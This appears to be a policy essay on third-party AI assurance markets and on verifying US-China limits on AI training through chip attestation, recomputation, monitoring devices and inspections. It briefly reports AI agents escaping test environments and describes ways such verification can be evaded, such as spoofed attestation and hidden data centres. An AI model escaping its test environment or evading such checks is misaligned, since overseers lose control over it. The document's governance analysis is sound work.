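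Customers will pay more for certified systems only if careless developers find the certificate hard to get. Suppose customers would pay 40 more for a system they knew to be well tested, and the certificate costs a careful developer 15 and a careless one 60, because the careless one has to fix its product first. The careful developer would gain 25 by getting certified and the careless one would lose 20, so only the careful one has reason to do it, and customers can use the certificate to distinguish them. If both can get it for 15 by writing the right documents, both will, and customers will learn nothing from it. They will then stop paying the extra 40, and each developer will have wasted 15.

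Nguyen predicts that independently validated systems will sell for higher prices but gives no figures. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Prices for evaluations are hard to compare because assessors design so many of them for a single client.

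#### Insurers

Insurance offers some support for the second step. Munich Re has covered failures of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the startup Armilla began selling AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London, and it assesses a customer's models before insuring them. (Armilla's head of AI policy co-wrote *Aiming for AI Interoperability*.) Another startup, AIUC, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

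Other insurers have moved toward excluding AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An exclusion could lead a company to buy separate AI cover and accept an evaluation as a condition. But it also lets the insurer avoid assessing AI risk, and the company may carry that risk itself.

A discount would be a better incentive, but insurers would need data to set it. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim, for an expected annual loss of $200,000. If a good evaluation showed that the chance was really 1%, the fair price of the policy would fall by $100,000, enough to pay for a $60,000 evaluation. The insurer will offer that discount only if past claims show that companies with good results lose less. Nguyen notes that independent researchers, not the government, run the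 AI Incident Database, which recorded more than 360 incidents in 2025. The database is useful, but an insurer also needs to know what each incident cost and how many similar systems caused no trouble. Nguyen proposes a federal reporting system modelled on aviation's, which could supply some of this data.

#### Allies and the advantage of being first

Nguyen's later work weakens the third step. With Tabassi and Duffy, he warns that the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to accept an American body funded by the AI industry as the judge of international standards. Nguyen and colleagues want allied governments to have seats on the body from the start. That might work, but it requires negotiation, whereas the original essay expected allies to adopt American standards because those standards were trustworthy.

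The fourth step also looks doubtful when compared with the older systems. Utah's early law on certificate authorities and government support for OSI didn't decide what the internet adopted. Standards became hard to displace when they had many users or a gatekeeper, and an American evaluation framework has neither yet. Nguyen is right that early habits can last, as magnetic stripes did on American cards. For now, the management certificate is the practice most likely to last, because companies can already buy one.

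### What happened in pilots and interviews

Kim and colleagues tried their assurance method on two real systems. The assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to users, collects documents, data and code, and grades each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. The assessor can also report not having had enough access to judge, a sensible option that a pass-or-fail grade leaves out.

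One system labelled business documents at a company with more than a thousand staff, but the company had already shut it down. In four interviews, the researchers found that managers had pushed for it largely to be seen doing something with AI. One employee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The other system, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including a user who wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some of the early reasoning was hard to recover.

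These findings are useful, and the first problem would have been cheapest for an assessor to find before anyone wrote any code. But the pilots tested only half the method. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to grade outcomes. They also adjusted the method after the first case and had no comparison group. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

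Six experts in AI auditing and governance also reviewed the method, and most thought it sound. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, since its internal team would know the business better. Three suggested that versions for particular industries might make companies more willing. Kim and colleagues conclude that organisations currently lack the incentives to undergo this kind of assurance, which counts against any theory that buyers are about to demand it.

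In Fathom's interviews, sellers of these services described the shortage. Brown said that clients can't tell which assessors are competent and called the field "the Wild West". Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that customers often don't specify what they want examined, so "AI audit" can mean a review of company policies or a statistical test for bias. Nobody knows who would be liable if a system passed an evaluation and then caused harm. All three interviewees would benefit from the market's growth, but they have little reason to say that customers can't tell good assessors from bad ones.

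Part of the accreditation system that Fathom lists as missing already exists. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. But accreditation bodies have no agreed technical test method that they can require model evaluators to follow.

### Laws that create demand

New York City tried to create demand for audits by law. Since 2023 it has enforced a ban on automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers soon after enforcement began and found published audits from 18. The other 373 may have broken the law or may have decided that their software fell outside its definition. Outsiders could not tell which, just as the recipient of an email without a digital signature cannot tell whether it is forged or the sender does not sign email.

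Connecticut's new online safety law, signed in May 2026, requires the state's consumer protection department to run a pilot in which independent organisations check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The official summary, OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), says that the department may approve up to five of these organisations and that a separate institute must evaluate the results. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes a four-year scheme in which companies can earn seals of approval. Participation is voluntary, according to Fathom, which supported the legislation. BABL AI gives the pilot's start date as 1 July 2027.

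The state will at least decide who may act as a verifier, so customers won't have to rely on reputation alone. Competition among as many as five verifiers could keep prices down, though it could also reward the most lenient ones. It is much less certain that companies will want the seal. Connecticut is a small market, and a developer that sells nationally would lose little by ignoring a voluntary seal. The pilot would be more informative if the evaluators compared complaints and failures at participating companies with those at similar companies that stayed out.

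Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that substantially follows NIST's framework may be able to use that as part of its legal defence. The law gives companies a reason to follow the framework, but no reason to pay an outsider to check them, except perhaps to collect evidence for a court.

The EU has far more power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and restrict their sale. It can also impose fines as large as those for failing to mark AI-made content. Developers of the most capable models who sign a voluntary code commit to using independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Signing is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations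 of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing.

In the adoption model, the Commission can make p very large for a developer that wants European customers. It can also act without a finished certification scheme, because it can test a model itself. But it may have to defend its test results in court against companies that know the models better and can point to every disagreement about how to measure them.

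### Evaluators who depend on developers

An evaluator who needs a developer's money or permission has a reason to be lenient. Sullivan told Fathom that people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business". Nguyen and colleagues compare such evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. PCI DSS assessors, whose clients also choose and pay them, have passed companies that suffered huge thefts soon afterwards.

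An evaluator can depend on a company for access even when it doesn't depend on it for money. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed the terms under which METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed a risk report from August 2026. The reviewers worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. There is no sign that Anthropic abused its power, but a reader who sees only favourable reviews can't know whether a company vetoed others. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on access for independent evaluators.

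Nguyen and colleagues propose paying for the safety specifications entirely with money from outside the industry, letting developers fund shared testing equipment, and giving the evaluations to public-interest institutions. Developers would sign multi-year agreements that tie funding and access together, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. An experiment in pollution auditing supports separating the evaluator from the client. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central pool and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluation has far fewer qualified people to assign, and a model's failures are harder to recheck than a factory's emissions. But Connecticut, with up to five approved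 verifiers, could try something similar.

### Certificates that are too easy to get

Kim and colleagues worry that companies may use assurance for show, and the arithmetic above suggests this would be rational whenever a company can pass on documents alone. Publishing only a seal makes the problem worse, because a company that barely passed looks the same as one that did very well.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes tiers. The entry level would use evidence that many developers already produce, and higher levels would require stronger proof of good results in use. This would keep early costs low and give companies a reason to improve, but it could also leave most of them at the bottom with a mark that customers overrate. Kim and colleagues suggest exploring regular publication of assurance reports, which would help specialist buyers and journalists more than ordinary customers. Companies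 have some reason to resist publication, since a disclosed weakness can help a competitor, an attacker or someone suing them.

For now, assessors could make narrower claims. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the American digital rights group CDT, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A certificate specifying which version was tested, with which tools, for which harms and with how much access would be less useful for advertising, but buyers could rely on it.

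### Rival national standards

A developer that sells worldwide may have to satisfy an American framework, European standards and China's filing rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. It reports that companies don't know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Incompatible standards can unintentionally protect the biggest companies, because large developers can afford to repeat the tests for each market, while a small one may give up on a market.

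Some of the differences reflect real disagreements. Democratic governments are unlikely to accept China's political tests as evidence of safety, and China has little reason to accept an American body's judgement of what its chatbots may say. Countries could still use the same measurements and make their own decisions about the results. For example, two laboratories could agree on how to test whether a model helps someone break into a power station's computers and report the results in the same form, while each government sets its own limit. The institutes' joint tests are an early attempt at this among friendly countries. For the United States and China to do the same, each would also have to decide which tests are too dangerous to show the other.

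## Checking AI commitments between the United States and China since 2023

Most of the checks described so far work because the parties being checked want to pass. A website that fails the certificate check loses visitors, and an airline that fails its audit loses partners. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train AI models, each might gain most by secretly breaking the limit while the other kept to it, so they would face a cooperation problem as well as a coordination problem. Checking would also be riskier, because an inspector in a rival's data centre could learn how its best models work or what its military uses them for, whereas a browser needs only a public key that the site already publishes.

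Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. They made verification a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other. Neither government has accepted such a limit.

### One promise: no training run above 10²⁵ operations

Suppose each country promises that no training run will use more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning the additions and multiplications that chips perform to adjust a model's weights. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to decide which general-purpose models it presumes to carry systemic risk. The largest runs are now well above it, so a real agreement would probably choose another number, but the accounting would be the same:

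operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Take 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100), running at 40% of capacity for 30 days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

This run violates the commitment on its 29th day. At 35% of capacity, it would end the month at 0.91 × 10²⁵ and comply. An inspector who knew the exact chip count and dates would still have to measure the share of capacity the chips had used, to within a few percentage points.

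Small sites matter too if the run can take longer. At 40% of capacity, about 800 of these chips would reach the limit in a year. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the large site needs 14 megawatts. The small one needs about 1.1 megawatts, no more than a big office building might use.

| What the inspector needs to know | Why | What the answer could expose |
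|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist, including undeclared ones? | Undeclared chips could do the whole run | Secret facilities |
| How fast is each chip, and at what precision? | Many chips do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones | Training methods |
| How hard did the chips work, and for how long? | 35% or 40% of capacity decides the result | Engineering efficiency, a trade secret |
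| Were they training a model or answering users? | Only training counts towards the limit | Customers' data, or military and intelligence work |
| Was it one run or several? | A developer could stop at 0.9 × 10²⁵ and resume later under another name | Model weights and research plans |
| Did other sites take part? | Several data centres could share one run | Network layout |

Answering some of these questions requires definitions. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from them, so the treaty would have to state whether generating them counts as training.

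The promise is also a negative one, that no training run exceeded the limit. A developer can show that a particular run stayed under the limit by opening its records, but to prove the wider claim, a country has to account for every chip that could have taken part in a run. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat this as one of the main difficulties. They deliberately assume a hard version of the problem, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too.

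Better algorithms would also weaken the limit over time. If they halved the operations needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in three years. The parties would have to keep agreeing on lower limits.

### Ways to check

Most proposals focus on chips because inspectors can count and locate them, unlike algorithms or data. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early design. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the weights it was working on, the developer would keep enough records to explain those traces, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

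Two later papers classify verification methods differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections would presumably count as oversight, recomputing part of a training run as proof, and monitoring devices as infrastructure. Shih and colleagues consider the three types complementary and at different stages of maturity.

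| Method | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | On sale for commercial use | The chips' owner can attack them physically |
| Separate monitoring devices | Mostly designs and early prototypes | Both countries have to trust the device and install it everywhere |
| Network measurement | Ordinary equipment, little tested against a state that cheats | A cheat can disguise traffic, and detailed readings leak secrets |
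| Power measurement | Meters and satellite images are mature | Shows that a site is busy but not what it is doing |
| Recomputing samples | Research stage | Covers only the runs a developer declares |
| Inspection | Routine in nuclear and chemical arms control | Visitors see secrets, and a chip looks the same whatever it ran |
| Intelligence | In constant use | A government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source |
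| Whistleblowers | Protection schemes exist in some countries | A state can treat the informant as a spy |

Chip attestation closely resembles the browser's check:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes fingerprints of the low-level software it loads.
3. The person checking sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints, so a recording of an old answer won't work.
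4. The checker follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

This proves that a genuine chip is running approved software at that moment, but it does not count operations. Counting them would require the approved software to keep a tally that the chip's owner could not alter, and both governments would have to inspect and accept the software.

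Recomputation checks a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose a developer saves the model at regular intervals, dividing the run into 1,000 stretches, and gives the inspector a fingerprint of each saved version and of the data used, so that neither can be changed later without detection. The inspector then picks stretches at random, repeats them on a trusted computer and compares the results. If the developer had falsified 50 of the 1,000, checking 60 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), using 6% of the original computing. Rounding can produce slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to tolerate small mismatches, and a clever cheat might hide something in them. Even if every result matches, recomputation cannot detect a second run that nobody declared.

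Monitoring devices could help with that gap at known sites. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, so a device on the cables between them could record the traffic or limit it to a rate that is fast enough for answering users but slows large-scale training. Harack and colleagues combine such devices with a data centre that both countries have verified, where inspectors could examine records without taking them away. They think that, with serious effort, the two countries could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, noting that many of the technologies don't exist yet or still need stress-testing. The two views are compatible, since "a few years" depends on a large programme of work by governments that have yet to agree on a limit.

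Weak detection methods can be effective in combination. In the first section's invented example, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded 25%. Six independent methods, each with a 5% chance of catching a violation, would together have a 26.5% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁶). But the methods' independence is doubtful. A country that hides a data centre inside a military base avoids the inspectors, the meters and the attached devices. If that leaves only three working methods, the combined chance falls to 14%.

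### Would commerce put the hardware in place?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data hidden from the owner of the computer processing it. Companies developed it for customers such as a hospital that wants to rent a cloud company's machines without letting the company read its patients' records. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that these commercial tools could also become the basis for checking AI agreements. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing. Customers could use it to confirm which model is answering them, and developers could let auditors examine their systems in more depth without handing over their models' weights. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated part of this by running mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation.

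The approach can also protect the checker's secrets. Harack points out that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, which is another reason to keep the questions secret. If the hardware hides the test from the developer and the model from the tester, the United States and China might be able to test each other's models with questions they would be unwilling to share.

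Harack is probably right about the commercial demand. In the adoption model, b is large because the hospital is protected even if no other customer uses the feature. Buyers of the newest chips also get the feature whether or not they asked for it, so it can spread without any agreement between states.

The hospital wants to hide what its rented chips are doing, but a treaty inspector checking a limit on training needs a reliable record of what chips are doing. Confidential computing alone could even make monitoring harder, since a cloud company would know less about what its customers run. Harack proposes "verifiable confidential computing", which keeps the work private but lets its owner prove later what it was. The hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, similar to the fingerprints in the recomputation example, and a neutral data centre would check them against the real files.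 Some companies might pay for this because one set of proofs could satisfy several regulators, but most customers would have no use for it.

Coverage is another problem because a company that sells a verified service chooses which computations to prove, and its customers care only about those. A treaty also has to cover chips that their owners would rather not disclose. For years, websites encrypted only their checkout pages because they had no reason to pay for encryption elsewhere, and verified computing could similarly remain limited to banks and hospitals.

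Harack also accepts that today's confidential computing was not built to withstand a great power, and thinks it is suitable for work of low to medium sensitivity. Attackers with far fewer resources than a great power may also be able to defeat it. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory, recovered keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, and could then make Nvidia chips appear to be running in protected mode when they weren't. A cloud company that did this would risk its business and a lawsuit, but a government checking on a rival has to assume that the rival owns the building, employs the technicians and has unlimited time.

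Companies could still supply a good deal, including common formats, chips with a built-in identity, and engineers who understand the technology. Governments would probably have to supply the devices that record what every chip did.

### Whose key is in the chip?

Website operators never share their private keys with the certificate authority, which is one reason China can tolerate so many American certificates. An AI chip, by contrast, gets its key from the manufacturer, and its chain of certificates ends at that manufacturer's root. Whoever controls the root could certify software as a genuine chip, and that software could report whatever its author wanted.

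So if China relied on Nvidia's attestations to check American data centres, it would be trusting an American company to vouch for American compliance. The United States would have the same problem with chips from Huawei. A chip keeps the root it was made with, whereas a browser maker can drop one certificate authority and accept another. Google can give websites until March to replace their P-256 certificates, but a key burned into a chip may be permanent, so a flaw in its signature method could last as long as the chip.

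Harack and colleagues favour narrow-purpose verification hardware partly because it avoids having to trust the AI chip. A device that only records traffic can be simple enough for both countries to examine, and each could take some apart at random. If someone had tampered with 10 of 1,000 devices, dismantling 100 would have about a 65% chance of exposing at least one of the ten. That may be enough to discourage tampering, but it wouldn't reassure military commanders whose computers are on the same network.

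On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and lawmakers had in fact proposed such features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or any means of remote control. The regulator published no technical evidence, and the accusation suited the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

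The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow chips to be tracked through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never in writing.

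The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's signing key and answering from somewhere closer to the server.

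Inspections have a simpler weakness: a company that knows the date can move chips beforehand. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the version a House committee passed in March asks for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. That version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement. Congress may add the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text Rehman expected in December.

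Nvidia has started to act without a legal requirement. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December the company announced it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Nvidia can enforce this check by refusing to sell, so the check could spread quickly among companies that have no other source of top chips.

But these measures help one country enforce its own export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, assesses location checks for that purpose. The measures don't show what a chip is computing or who is renting it, and they give China no information about American chips. They also make the trust problem worse. The quickest way to get verification hardware into data centres is to build it into American chips, but China has good reason to avoid chips that send information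 to the US government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they could buy with a licence, and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### A missile treaty that came before its inspectors

Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that better verification makes agreements possible. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and new verification methods had made such a deal more realistic. But most of the checking could start only after the two sides had signed, which makes the treaty a less convenient precedent for AI.

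The treaty required each country to list its missiles and their locations, and gave the other the right to visit those sites and watch the missiles being destroyed. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans were allowed to X-ray part of what left the factory. The X-ray machine came into use only in 1990, after more argument over how it would operate. The Americans could not have gained this access to the factory through commercial demand or unilateral research.

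Both sides feared exposing secrets. American negotiators had demanded inspections at any suspect site but scaled this back in 1987, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right at American defence plants. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

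An AI limit would be harder to check in one important way, because AI chips would remain legal and common, and only a particular use of them would break the rule. The treaty banned whole classes of missile, so a single one in the wrong place was a violation.

Governments can still do the research beforehand. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Treaties can also offer benefits in return for access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help members with peaceful uses of the technology, and suggests sharing safe AI applications similarly. That might attract countries with little AI of their own, but it would be a weak inducement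 for China or the United States, which can both build it themselves.

### What the two governments have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. The only formal round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the mismatch between the American team of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this agreement with official talks about military AI more broadly.

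At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranked the planned dialogue among the summit's most important results.

The talks took place in September. Before they began, Chen (2026) described them in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

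After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced in nearly the same words that they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House also called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit.

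On 10 November, a week before Trump's visit to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Bessent said, "We also expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced ...", and added that this would happen before the models' release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an expectation, not an agreement, and it is unclear whether the exchange took place. AsiaOne's account of what Bessent said after the summit doesn't mention testing.

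In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

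Harack and colleagues' estimates of what states could verify give a way to judge these steps. The categories in their report don't match the talks exactly, but the closest ones are these:

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent expected it | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
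| Responding to AI incidents | Both governments agreed to set up a channel | No | Maybe |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, by Bessent's account | Very limited | Limited |
| Limits on computing in data centres | No agreement | No | Yes |

The incident channel can be useful without verification, since both countries may want a warning if an AI agent escapes or attacks a bank. But it depends on voluntary reports, and a government would be most tempted to stay silent about an incident in its own military. The promise about human involvement is bigger, but it falls in the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to check. An outsider who examines a drone can't easily tell whether a person approved its target.

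Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its export controls on advanced chips. It released the new rules days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. BIS (2026) said the rules were meant to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

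The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The chip in the 10²⁵ example scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 when working on 16-bit numbers, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of capacity, they would take about 386 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule also adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a run between them.

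Washington therefore already has a workable way of measuring computing power at roughly the scale a treaty might need. But the rule limits Chinese companies' access to chips wherever the chips are, sets no limit for American companies, and relies on companies knowing who their customers are. To Beijing, it looks like an attempt to win the competition, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to use chips with no American key inside. Bessent said competition between the countries would not affect the understanding on military AI.

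In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open after Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their unfinished business from November includes tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
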